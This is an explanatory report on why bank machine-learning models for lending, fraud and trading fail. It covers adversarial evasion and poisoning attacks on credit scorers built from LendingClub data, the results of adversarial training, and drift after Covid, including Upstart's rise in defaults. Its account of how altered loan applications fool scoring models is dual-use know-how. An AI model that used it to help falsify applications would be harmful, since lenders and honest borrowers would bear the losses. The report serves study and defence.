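# How Machine-Learning Models in Banking Fail Under Attack and on Unfamiliar Data

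## What bank models decide and how their inputs can mislead them

A machine-learning model in banking is a formula that a computer has fitted to past records of borrowers, payments or prices, and that a bank then applies to new records. Lenders use these models to estimate who will repay a loan, payment firms to flag transactions that look like fraud, and trading desks to forecast prices. A model that did well in its builders' tests can still fail badly in use.

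Someone may design an input to make the model give a wrong answer. The economy may change until old records are a poor guide to new customers. The open-source software the model runs on may also contain an honest mistake or be used in a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust and install. A package often has dependencies, which are other packages it needs to run, so a bank may be running code that nobody there chose.

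The evidence for these failures is uneven. Researchers have made models fail in laboratories, often with more freedom than a criminal would have. Banks and their partners have lost money or made errors in live systems, and supervisors have warned of failures that might happen. A laboratory attack that works nine times in ten shows that the attack is possible, but not how often anyone has tried it on a bank.

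### From a record to a decision

The model takes a loan application as a row of input fields, such as income, existing debts, years in the job and late payments on record. It turns them into a score, usually an estimated probability that the borrower will default (fail to repay as agreed). The bank lends if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise it declines, asks for more documents or passes the file to an employee. The bank sets the threshold separately from the model, based on business considerations. A bank that earns little on a good loan and loses a lot on a bad one will set it low.

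Payment models do the same job in a fraction of a second. According to the European Union's banking authority, the EBA (2025), banks look for anomalies in patterns such as amounts, frequencies and counterparties (whoever is on the other side of the payment). If the score is high, the bank blocks the payment or holds it until the customer confirms it. In trading, the fields are recent prices, volumes and the orders waiting in the market. The score is a predicted price move, and a large enough prediction triggers an order to buy or sell. That order enters the market, so it becomes part of the next input to this model and everyone else's.

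Banks use several types of model. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. The banks mainly used models built from decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the fields, for both credit scoring and fraud detection. They used neural networks, which pass the fields through layers of weighted sums, mainly for fraud detection. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) puts gradient boosting at 32% of all reported uses of AI, far ahead of any other type. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

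### How widely banks use such models

The newest official figures on AI use come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the responding firms used AI. The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but the regulators cautioned against comparing the surveys directly because the respondents and the scope had changed. The 196 respondents included insurers and investment firms as well as banks. In the 2024 survey, 94% of the international banks that responded used AI in their British operations. KPMG's *Innovation drive* cites European Central Bank (ECB) data showing that over 85% of significant European banks, broadly the largest ones, used AI.

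None of these percentages shows how many models approve loans or stop payments. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of the systems in the 2026 survey. The numbers for credit and fraud are smaller and can be roughly estimated from the ECB annex to the workshop findings. Ten of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring, and those ten were about 67% of all significant banks that reported this use in production, which implies a total of about 15. The same calculation for fraud detection (ten banks, about 26%) gives nearly 40, out of the around 110 banks that file these reports. The estimate probably understates the use of statistical scoring because, as Singh and colleagues point out, it is still unclear whether logistic regression, an old and common way to build a credit score, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

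Many of the systems come from outside suppliers. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that suppliers built 17% of all reported systems in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Among the systems that firms rated most important to their business, the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years. While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they build themselves, 24% reported it for the AI they buy, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. More than half reported difficulty applying model risk management to a vendor's model. Model risk management is a bank's process for testing, approving, monitoring and withdrawing models, and it is hard to carry out on a formula that the bank cannot inspect.

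In 2024, firms told the Bank of England that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 survey asked about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over several steps. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of respondents expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting their plans for the next year. People are therefore still involved in many decisions, but an employee who reviews only the files a model flags will not see the ones it passed.

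### A loan score with two fields

A small invented lender is enough to show how both an attack and a recession do their damage. It uses two fields. The first, x₁, is the debt ratio: the percentage of monthly income that goes on debt payments. The second, x₂, is the number of late payments in the past two years. A logistic model gives each field a weight, adds up the result and converts the sum into a probability of default:

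z = −4 + 0.05x₁ + 0.6x₂

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A computer sets the weights by searching for the values that make the defaults and repayments recorded on old loans most probable. In this example, one late payment counts as much as 12 points of debt ratio, because its weight of 0.6 is twelve times the weight of 0.05 on each point.

The lender earns £500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £4,500 on a default. At a default rate of 10%, nine gains exactly cover one loss, so the lender declines anyone whose score is 10% or more.

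An applicant earns £3,000 a month, pays £900 of it on debts and has one late payment. The debt ratio is 30%, the sum z is −1.9 and the score is 13.0%, so the lender declines the application.

### The applicant changes one field

The applicant then reapplies and states an income of £3,750. The debt ratio on the form falls to 24%, which lowers z to −2.2 and the score to 9.98%. The lender approves the application, although the applicant's finances have not changed and the real risk is still 13%.

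This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input to a finished model but not the model itself. The attacker starts with a record x whose score, f(x), is on the unfavorable side of the threshold and looks for an allowed change d that moves the score, f(x + d), to the other side. Here x = (30, 1) and d = (−6, 0). The altered record is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output.

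Most of the difficulty is in deciding which changes count as "allowed". If the applicant wrote 24% in the ratio field but left income at £3,000 and debt payments at £900, the three numbers would be inconsistent and a simple check would catch the form. A feature constraint is a rule that the fields of a valid record must satisfy together. An attack that ignores such rules may look strong in a laboratory but be useless against a real lender. An honest change can also produce the same d. If the applicant had paid off a card, reducing monthly debt payments to £720, the ratio would also be 24%. The false income is an attack because it lowered the score without lowering the risk.

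Any claim about an attack needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Our applicant wants an approval, can change the stated income but not the credit bureau's record of late payments, and knows only that high debts count against a borrower. If the lender checks income against payroll records, the attack fails, even though the formula is unchanged. A stronger attacker might know the weights and work out that a ratio just above 24% is enough for approval. Researchers often assume that attackers know this much, and whether they do matters in tests of credit models built from the loan records of LendingClub, an American online lender.

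Attackers without such knowledge can build a model on similar data, find an input that fools it, and send that input to the bank. This works when the input also fools the bank's model, which is called transferability. Scores from tree-based models, the most common kind in the British figures, move in steps, so an attacker has no smooth slope to follow. For example, the score may stay the same while the debt ratio falls from 30% to 26%, then drop at 25% because several trees test whether the ratio exceeds 25%.

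One defence is adversarial training, in which builders train the model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. The invented lender would add past defaulters with understated debt ratios to its training records. The model would then tend to give less weight to the debt ratio and more to late payments, which applicants cannot edit. Honest applicants with low debts would be worse off, because their low debts would count for less.

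In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data from which the bank trains or retrains the model, so the application itself can be truthful. Suppose false records, in which people with late payments repay without trouble, lower the model's weight on late payments from 0.6 to 0.2. The applicant with a true ratio of 30% and one late payment now scores 9.1% and gets the loan, as do similar applicants. The attacker needs access to the training data and must wait for the next retraining. None of the 13 banks described by Singh and colleagues lets a model keep learning by itself after deployment, so the false records would have to enter through planned retraining. Some reports about poisoning in finance have been warnings rather than accounts of actual attacks. In 2022, Gizmodo reported researchers' fear that attackers would feed slanted data to the algorithms that gauge market sentiment,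 but it did not name a firm that had suffered such an attack.

### A recession doubles the defaults

A model can go wrong with no attacker at all. Write y for the outcome, default or repayment. The data that a lender meets follow a joint distribution, which splits into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x)

P(x) is the mix of applicants, such as how many have a debt ratio of 10% and how many have one of 30%. P(y | x) is the chance of default for applicants with given field values. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The shift is called data drift when P(x) changes and concept drift when P(y | x) changes, and both can happen at once. Bankers use these terms more loosely. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) uses "data drift" for changes in the underlying data and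 "concept drift" for changes in their statistical properties, but either description could cover a change in P(x) or P(y | x).

For example, a bank might approve 3,000 borrowers with no late payments, a third of them with a debt ratio of 10%, a third with 20% and a third with 30%. The formula predicts default rates of about 3%, 5% and 8% for the three groups. In an ordinary year, these predictions are accurate. Then a recession doubles the default rate in every group.

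| Debt ratio | Score | Defaults per 1,000, ordinary year | Lender's result | Defaults per 1,000, recession | Lender's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 30 | +£350,000 | 60 | +£200,000 |
| 20% | 5% | 50 | +£250,000 | 100 | £0 |
| 30% | 8% | 80 | +£100,000 | 160 | −£300,000 |

A profit of £700,000 has become a loss of £100,000. This is pure concept drift, because the same people apply with the same fields, but those fields now point to different outcomes.

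Ranking accuracy, or AUC, a common measure of model quality, barely changes in the recession. It is the chance that a model scores a random bad case as riskier than a random good one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For these borrowers, AUC rises slightly, from 0.610 in the ordinary year to 0.617 in the recession, because the doubling of defaults removes the largest share of good borrowers from the riskiest group. But the model is no longer well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities don't match the rates that then occur. It predicted 160 defaults, and 320 occurred.

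When the model still ranks borrowers in the right order, the bank can easily correct for the change once it knows its size, by halving the threshold to 5% or doubling every score. Real downturns seldom change every borrower's risk by the same factor. If one industry collapses and others do not, the ranking becomes wrong too, and multiplying every score by the same number will not fix it. Upstart, an American company whose models score loans for banks, had to deal with changing default rates after the Covid pandemic.

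Data drift is often milder. If a new broker sends the lender mostly applicants with a debt ratio of 30%, so that the groups number 500, 500 and 2,000, defaults in an ordinary year rise from 160 to 200. The formula predicts all 200, and every score is still right. Data drift becomes a problem when applicants fall outside the range of the old records. Someone with a debt ratio of 60% and no late payments gets a score of 27%, but the formula produces that score by extending the fitted curve into a range where the lender has no loans to compare it with.

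Attack and drift can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose half the borrowers who state a ratio of 24% with one late payment actually have a ratio of 30%. Loans with those stated fields will default at about 11.5% instead of 10%. To the lender's analysts, this looks exactly like concept drift, and they cannot tell from the default rate alone whether the cause is a change in the economy or false information on the forms.

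### Why a good test result gives no warning

Model builders usually set aside a random part of their records, fit the model to the rest, and count its errors on the part they set aside. This catches overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training records that do not recur in new ones. But a random split draws the test and training records from the same source, so the test estimates how the model would do on more borrowers from the same distribution P(x, y).

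Testing on more loans from the ordinary year does not reveal the default rate in a recession. A random sample of 3,000 loans from that year estimates its 5.3% default rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, and 30,000 loans would narrow the margin to about a quarter of a point, but the recession rate is 10.7%. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers, is an even weaker test. The lender approved all 3,000 borrowers and 2,840 repaid, so the model scores 94.7%, the same as a rule that approves everyone. Testing on the latest months instead of a random sample is better because it can detect a drift that has already begun.

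Ordinary tests also miss attacks because they measure average accuracy on records that people happened to submit, whereas an attacker chooses the record. Suppose a payment model blocks 70 out of 100 fraudulent payments in a test, and thieves could get 40 of those 70 through by altering fields they control. Ordinary accuracy on fraud is 70%. Robust accuracy, the share of cases the model still gets right under a stated attack, is 30%. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the model's decision as the study defines it, is 40 out of 70, or 57%. An ordinary test report includes only the first of these figures.

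Lenders also never learn whether the people they declined would have repaid, so the test is least informative about applicants just above the threshold, who are the ones with a reason to alter a form.

In 2021 the Bank of England concluded that models need more continuous monitoring and validation than static testing provides. DIGIT reports that, among firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Monitoring a model's accuracy also takes longer when outcomes are slow to appear. A trading desk learns within seconds or days whether a forecast was right, and a payment firm hears from defrauded customers within weeks. But a lender that counts a loan as defaulted after three missed monthly payments cannot record any defaults on new loans for the first three months, and it keeps lending on the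 old scores during that time.

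## Attacks on credit-scoring models built from LendingClub data

The invented applicant got a loan by changing one field. Real loan records have dozens of fields, many of them related, so changing one to improve the applicant's chances can create a mismatch with another that reveals the deception. Researchers have measured how much this protects a lender, mostly using records from LendingClub, an American online lender. The records are public and show who repaid, so anyone can train a credit model on them and attack it. All the attacks described here were on researchers' own models, and none of the studies reports a loss at a lender.

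### Why a loan record is harder to attack than an image

Early research on adversarial examples dealt mainly with images. If someone slightly brightens a few hundred pixels, the result is still a valid picture, but a loan record can become impossible after a single edit. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, wrote down the rules that a LendingClub record must satisfy. They found 94 limits on the values of single fields, 19 fields that applicants cannot change because LendingClub controls them, and 10 relationships between fields. One of the relationships is the formula for the monthly instalment:

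I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Here L is the amount borrowed, R the monthly interest rate, T the number of months and I the monthly instalment. For a $10,000 loan at 12% a year, R is 0.01 and the instalment is $332.14 over 36 months or $222.44 over 60.

An attacker may want the longer term because a smaller monthly payment looks easier to afford. But changing only the term leaves a record with 60 payments of $332.14, which would repay a loan of about $14,930. The lender's software can reject that record without running the credit model. A valid record also needs the new instalment and new values for every field that depends on it. If the bank calculates the instalment as a share of income, for example, the figure for someone earning $3,000 a month has to fall from 11.1% to 7.4%.

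Applicants may not be able to see some of those dependent fields. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes lenders that compute extra fields internally and reject any record whose fields are inconsistent. In the 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues added computed fields and found that this protected models about as well as adversarial training did.

The 2021 team ran a standard attack from image research, which ignored the rules, on 4,000 loans. It fooled a neural network on 22.2% of them, but every altered record broke a rule. The team then used mathematical software to look for a valid record close to each altered one. This also failed, because either the software found no valid record close enough or the corrected record no longer fooled the model.

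### A gradient search, then a genetic search

The rules give much less protection against an attack that accounts for them from the start. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) presents a two-stage attack of this kind. The researchers then used it in TabularBench, their 2024 benchmark of how well models for tabular data resist attack. The threat model favors the attacker, who is assumed to know the model's weights and all the rules.

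The first stage uses the gradient, which shows how fast the model's error grows as each field changes. The attack moves the fields in the direction that increases the error, so that a borrower who will default looks more like one who will repay. To keep the record valid, it subtracts a penalty for every broken rule:

objective = model's error − sum of penalties

For the instalment rule, the penalty is the gap between the stated instalment and the one the formula gives. Changing the term of the $10,000 loan from 36 to 60 months creates a gap of $109.70. After each move, a repair step recalculates any field that a formula determines, so the instalment becomes $222.44. The attack also pulls the record back if it is too far from the original. It makes ten moves, which get smaller when progress stalls.

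"Too far" means a distance of more than 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every field runs from 0 to 1, as in the 2021 experiments, an attacker can move one field by half its range or four fields by a quarter each, which are large changes for a loan application.

If the gradient search finds no valid record that the model misclassifies, the attack runs a genetic search. This search starts with copies of the original record, which satisfies every rule, then mixes and mutates them. Each round keeps the candidates with lower predicted risk, smaller changes and fewer broken rules. TabularBench runs 100 rounds of 100 new candidates, so the search can try 10,000 versions of one application. Because it needs the model's score for each version but no gradient, it also works on decision trees.

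The two searches succeed on different loans. Simonetto and colleagues found that the gradient search cut the share of bad loans caught by a network called VIME from 67.0% to 2.6%, while the genetic search alone cut it to 24.1%. The genetic search did better against another network, TabTransformer, cutting the share to 10.7%, compared with 27.1% for the gradient search. Two older gradient attacks had almost no effect on any of the credit models, so a lender that tested only with those would have wrongly concluded that its model was safe.

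### How five neural networks did in TabularBench

The credit task in TabularBench has 1,220,092 loans, 28 features (input fields) and 9 constraints, but the appendix lists 47 features, after splitting categories into yes-or-no columns, and 10 constraints. A fifth of the borrowers failed to repay. TabularBench calls their loans "rejected", but LendingClub had approved every loan in the data, so the models were never trained or tested on applicants the company had turned down.

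Simonetto and colleagues trained five types of neural network to flag loans that would fail. They attacked only bad loans that the network had correctly flagged. The accuracy they report is therefore the percentage of bad loans caught. The table shows this percentage with and without an attack.

| Network | How it works | Standard training, no attack | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
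|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | Interprets each category in the context of the others | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | Shrinks most of its weights towards zero | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | Learns partly by filling in hidden values | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | Switches off fields that it can do without | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | Chooses which fields to use at each step | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

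Before the attack, the five networks scored within about three percentage points of each other. A lender could not have predicted from an ordinary test that STG would still catch more than half of the bad loans under attack while RLN would catch none. STG may have done well because it switched off fields that the attack could change, but the benchmark does not test this explanation.

None of the networks performed very well even before the attacks. RLN's AUC was 0.719, and only about a third of the loans it flagged ended in default.

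### What adversarial training repaired and what it broke

Adversarial training worked well for two of the networks. Under attack, RLN went from catching no bad loans to catching 63.0%, and TabTransformer went from 7.9% to 70.3%. The benchmark's other measures imply that the training also raised the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged, from about 37% to 39% for RLN and from about 38% to 45% for TabTransformer.

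Adversarial training improved VIME only slightly and made the other two networks much worse. Even without an attack, STG then caught only 15.6% of bad loans, and TabNet caught none because it approved everyone. TabNet's accuracy still rose from 65.6% to 79.9%, because four-fifths of borrowers repay. Its AUC fell from 0.722 to 0.656, so it could still rank borrowers to some extent, but nearly all its scores were on the same side of the threshold. Moving the threshold would catch some bad loans again, but the benchmark does not report how many of those an attacker could then get through.

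Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding synthetic loans to the training data, using six methods to generate them. STG recovered, catching 69% of unaltered bad loans with two of the methods. TabNet remained unusable. It flagged almost no borrowers with four of the methods, 14% of bad loans with another, and every borrower with the last.

Even without a collapse, the benefit of adversarial training can be small. In the 2021 experiments, the genetic search fooled a simpler neural network on 97.5% of loans. After Simonetto and colleagues retrained the network on valid altered records, the search still succeeded on 85.2%. A lender therefore has to test adversarial training on its own model, because the results for RLN do not show that it will work elsewhere.

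### The 2026 study of several attacks

TabularBench tests models against one strong attack. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether training a model against one attack protects it from others. The study used 396,030 LendingClub loans and three kinds of model: logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a network that weighs each field in light of the others).

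The researchers used four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every permitted field by a fixed amount in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes many smaller changes within the same limit. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's threshold. Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen fields to extreme values and requires no knowledge of the model. The researchers allowed changes to six fields: income, debt-to-income ratio, card balances, the share of available card credit in use, loan purpose and postal code. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which use gradients, could change only the first four.

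For each defended model, altered loans made up 20% of the training data. The table gives the transformer's AUC for each combination of training and test. FGSM and PGD share a column because their results were the same to three decimal places.

| Training data | No attack | FGSM or PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
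| With PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With a mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Protection was strongest when the test attack matched the training attack. FGSM training also protected against PGD, a similar method, but did nothing against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the transformer the best overall result and hardly changed its performance on unaltered loans. Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender, and found the same pattern.

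The undefended models lost much less performance than those in TabularBench. Still, DeepFool reduced the share of defaulters the transformer identified from 75.9% to 50.5%, a much larger drop than the fall in its AUC from 0.905 to 0.856.

The transformer's result after FGSM training looks too good, because the table shows that it ranked borrowers better under attack (0.980) than without one (0.901). Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM changes fields by a fixed amount, which the model partly learns to recognise. The share of good borrowers correctly approved stayed the same under the gradient attacks, which suggests that only defaulters' records changed. If so, the model can identify defaulters by the alteration itself. A real applicant could avoid detection by changing the fields by a different amount. The gains from DeepFool training are smaller but more believable, because its changes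 vary from loan to loan.

The study also allows changes that a lender would notice. It treats income and debt-to-income ratio as separate fields, so an attack can raise one without recalculating the other. An attack can change each field by up to 0.1 of its range. The highest income in the raw data is $8.7 million, and Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before rescaling but do not give a cut-off for income. Even with a cut-off of $1 million, an attack could add about $100,000 to the income of a borrower earning the median of $64,000.

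These models have an AUC of about 0.90 on unaltered loans, while those in TabularBench reach about 0.72 on loans from the same company. Neither paper explains the gap. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the LendingClub data contain fields that leak the outcome, which makes prediction trivially easy. If the 2026 study used such a version, it would probably understate the damage from attacks, because a model can rely on a field that leaks the outcome and that the attack is not allowed to change.

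### What an attack does to calibration and expected loss

In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (December 2025), Baviskar tried to estimate how much money a bank would lose under attack, which a drop in AUC does not measure. The study used a small neural network and an unnamed set of credit records. A PGD attack lowered the AUC from 0.735 to 0.658, with a limit on input changes numerically half that of the 2026 study.

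Calibration also got worse under attack. Baviskar grouped borrowers with similar scores and compared each group's predicted default rate with its actual one. The average gap rose from 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Expected loss, which multiplies each borrower's probability of default by the amount owed and the share of it that the bank would lose, rose by about 5%. Adversarial training reduced the calibration gap under attack to about 3 points, but it barely improved the model's ability to tell good borrowers from bad, raising the AUC only to 0.666.

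The 5% figure does not estimate how much fraud would cost a lender. Baviskar's attack pushes every score in the wrong direction, making good borrowers look risky and risky ones look good, whereas a fraudulent applicant would only try to look less risky. The calculation also uses the model's predicted probabilities, which the attack has distorted, instead of actual defaults.

If applicants only wanted approval, the lender's calculated expected loss would fall instead. The invented lender loses £4,500 on a default, so an applicant with a 13% risk of default has an expected loss of £585. After the applicant overstates income, the model predicts a 9.98% risk and the calculated loss falls to £449, although the true expected loss is still £585. A successful attack makes the loans look safer than they are, so the lender may set aside too little money to cover its losses.

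Another weakness of the study is that its limits apply mostly to one field at a time and do not ensure that fields agree with each other. The study's formula for the best decision threshold is also inverted, giving 90% instead of 10% with the invented lender's costs. Baviskar chose thresholds by trying a range of values, so this mistake should not have affected the reported results.

### Boosted trees and attacks through a copy

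European banks mainly use tree-based models for credit scoring, so results for neural networks may not apply to their models. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran the TabularBench attack on tree-based models trained for the same LendingClub task. Under attack, the share of bad loans caught by XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, fell from 67.9% to 10.3%. For a random forest, which averages many separately built trees, it fell from 64.6% to 27.5%. XGBoost held up slightly better than four of the five neural networks but far worse than the fifth, STG.

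The gradient stage does not work on trees, so the genetic search caused all of this damage. Trees were also harder to fool in the 2021 experiments, where the genetic search succeeded on 41.5% of loans against a random forest and 97.5% against a neural network with the same AUC.

Adversarial training, the main defence, has been tested less on tree models. Neither TabularBench nor Djilani and colleagues report results for an adversarially trained boosted model. An alternative is to make a model monotone, so that more debt, for example, can never lower the predicted risk. This removes unexpected dips in predicted risk that an attacker might exploit, but an applicant can still fool the model by overstating income, since higher income is supposed to lower the predicted risk. *Adversarial machine learning in microfinance* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at BRAC University, tested eight models against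 eight attacks and around 40 combinations of them. Calibrated groups of monotone models and adversarially trained transformers resisted best, while stacked tree models, which feed the output of some models into another, were among the more vulnerable.

An attacker can use a copy of a bank's model to attack the original, because altered loans that fool one model may also fool another, a property called transferability. Djilani and colleagues tested this by altering loans to fool one model and trying them on others. XGBoost caught only 10.2% of bad loans altered to fool VIME, which made them as damaging as a direct attack on XGBoost. Loans altered to fool STG barely affected XGBoost, which still caught 58.5%, so an attacker would not know in advance which copy would work.

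These copies had an unrealistic advantage because they learned from the same data as the target. Djilani and colleagues also tested attackers with less knowledge of that data and found that their attacks still worked, but much less well. The target was TabPFNv2, a model that makes predictions by comparing a new record with a set of example loans. Without an attack, it caught 59.6% of bad loans. This fell to 9.2% when the attacker's copy had exactly the same examples, 32.6% when the copy had different loans from the same lender, and 46.0% when it had only a tenth of the target's examples.

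### What a real applicant could do

Most of these experiments give the attacker full access to the model. Djilani and colleagues acknowledge that this may not represent most practical attacks and treat it as a worst case. A loan applicant usually sees a decision, perhaps with an interest rate, but not the model's score or weights.

Applicants also get few attempts. The genetic search can check 10,000 versions of one application, which would take 27 years at one a day. Each attempt leaves a record, and a lender can easily spot someone whose income changes every time they apply. A thief testing stolen cards can experiment much more freely. A loan applicant could more realistically run the search on a copy of the model and submit only the result.

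LendingClub's public records make an attack easier against a lender with similar customers and fields. A dishonest broker could also spread the effort across many applicants. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes an attack that searches for a single change effective on many records. It also describes a way to learn from data the rules that relate fields to one another, so an attacker with suitable records would not need a list of the lender's rules. However, the method cannot reveal fields that a bank calculates from private information.

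The studies are least realistic about what applicants can change. Applicants can easily falsify their income on a form, but lenders normally get card balances from a credit bureau, and paying off those balances may lower the real risk of default as well as the predicted risk. Similarly, someone who asks for 60 months instead of 36 is applying for a different loan with a smaller payment, and might repay it. The experiments still count the altered record as a bad loan because the borrower defaulted on the original one.

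None of the experiments includes a check that the information is true, such as the payroll check that would have stopped the invented applicant. They accept any record that is consistent, so a false income passes if the debt ratio matches it. Simonetto and colleagues note, citing earlier research with a major bank, that employees who review applications by hand could also stop some attacks. LendingClub's data include a field for whether the company verified a borrower's income. Niewzwaag and colleagues give this field to their models but do not use it to limit the attacks. Preventing the attacks from changing verified incomes would be a simple way to make the test more realistic.

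The headline figures also assume that every bad borrower attacks. If only one in a hundred did, and all of them succeeded, RLN would catch 67.6% of bad loans instead of 68.3%. No study here estimates how many applicants would try. The risk is greatest for a lender that approves loans automatically, relies on unverified income and receives many applications through the same broker.

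## Lending models after Covid and the experience of Upstart

The attacks on LendingClub models all required someone to alter a loan record, but the Covid pandemic made banks' models less accurate without any attacker. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. About nine of them (around 35%) said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models.

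Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, attribute this to sudden economic changes such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which a lender lets a borrower pause or reduce payments. Banks had to recalibrate their traditional models too.

The survey does not measure how much harm this did. Banks could describe an effect only as small or large, and Bholat and colleagues caution that the answers do not show what it meant for the banks' finances. Nor do they show how many bad loans the models approved or how many good customers they turned away. The survey was also early, since in August 2020 many borrowers who would later struggle were still on payment pauses. The banks do not seem to have lost faith in the technology. Half said Covid had made machine learning and data science more important to their future operations, and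 none said less important.

### How payment pauses and stimulus changed the records

Forbearance can lower a borrower's score under the invented lender's formula, because the formula counts late payments. A borrower with a debt ratio of 30% who misses one payment scores 13.0%. If the same borrower agrees a payment pause first, the lender records no late payment and the score is only 7.6%, even though the borrower is no better off. As more struggling people take pauses, a clean record comes to imply a higher risk than it did in the training data, which is concept drift.

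Government support had the opposite effect. Borrowers whose records suggested they would miss payments kept paying because the government had sent them money, so the same values in those records went with a lower risk while the money lasted.

Unemployment changed both the applications lenders received and how much risk a given application carried. Applicants who had already lost their jobs stated lower incomes, which is data drift. Others lost their jobs after approval, so details that used to indicate a safe borrower now indicated a riskier one.

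Britain's Bounce Back Loans produced another unfamiliar group of borrowers. The government guaranteed each loan in full, and banks lent without assessing whether businesses could repay. A model trained on businesses that had passed a credit check had few examples of businesses that would have failed one.

### Upstart's defaults halve and then return

Upstart's models estimate each applicant's risk and set an interest rate to match. Banks and credit unions make the loans. They usually keep the loans to safer borrowers and sell the riskier ones to institutional investors, so when the models underestimate risk, those lenders and investors bear most of the loss.

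In August 2022, Dave Girouard, then Upstart's chief executive, told shareholders (Upstart, 2022) that defaults on the company's platform had fallen by about 50% during 2020 and early 2021, when Americans were spending less and receiving stimulus payments. From late 2021, as the support ended, default rates returned to their pre-Covid levels and in some cases exceeded them. Going from half the normal rate to the normal rate meant that defaults doubled, as they did in the invented lender's recession.

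In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, Girouard (2022) gave the results for each quarter's loans. Among the loans that banks and credit unions kept, those from every quarter of 2018 to 2021 were on course to meet or beat their target returns. Among the loans that investors bought, Upstart expected 12 quarterly groups to beat their targets and five to miss. Those 17 groups probably include loans from early 2022, since 2018 to 2021 covers only 16 quarters.

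An investor who put the same amount into every group could expect a gross return of 9.8% a year, against a target of about 8%. These figures are Upstart's own forecasts and include payments that borrowers had not yet made. An investor who bought only in the five weak quarters would have missed the target in each of them.

Girouard said that Upstart had expected defaults to rise when the stimulus ended. The company evidently had not priced in the whole rise, or fewer groups would have been on course to miss their targets. Girouard responded that no credit model can reliably predict major economic events or changes in government policy, and that Upstart aims to reach its targets on average over a full economic cycle.

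Even so, some lenders and investors paused or reduced their lending through Upstart, including banks whose loans had met every target. Upstart forecast a 25% fall in revenue from the second quarter of 2022 to the third. Girouard blamed fear of a recession rather than the model, and announced that Upstart would fund some loans with its own money while it looked for investors willing to commit for longer. He also told shareholders that becoming a bank did not make sense for Upstart. By August 2026 the company had reversed that position. *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026) reported that it was planning a national bank that would replace its partner banks as the main lender, while investors would continue to buy the loans.

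### Why good ranking did not protect investors

Upstart defended its model in 2022 by pointing to its ranking of borrowers by risk. Girouard called separating high-risk from low-risk borrowers the "essential litmus test" of a model. In a table of almost two million loans, default rates rose steadily from Upstart's safest grade to its riskiest, even among borrowers with similar ordinary credit scores.

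An investor also needs to know how many borrowers will default. In March 2023 Upstart launched the Upstart Macro Index, which estimates how much the economy is raising or lowering defaults on its loans (Upstart, 2023). A value of 1.0 stands for the long-run average, and 1.7 means 70% more defaults.

Suppose a model predicts that 5% of a pool of borrowers will default in average conditions. At an index of 1.7, the rate becomes:

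5% × 1.7 = 8.5%

A safer pool rises from 2% to 3.4% and a riskier one from 10% to 17%. The three pools stay in the same order, so a test of ranking gives the same result. But on the invented lender's terms, the profit on 1,000 loans from the middle pool drops from £250,000 to £75,000.

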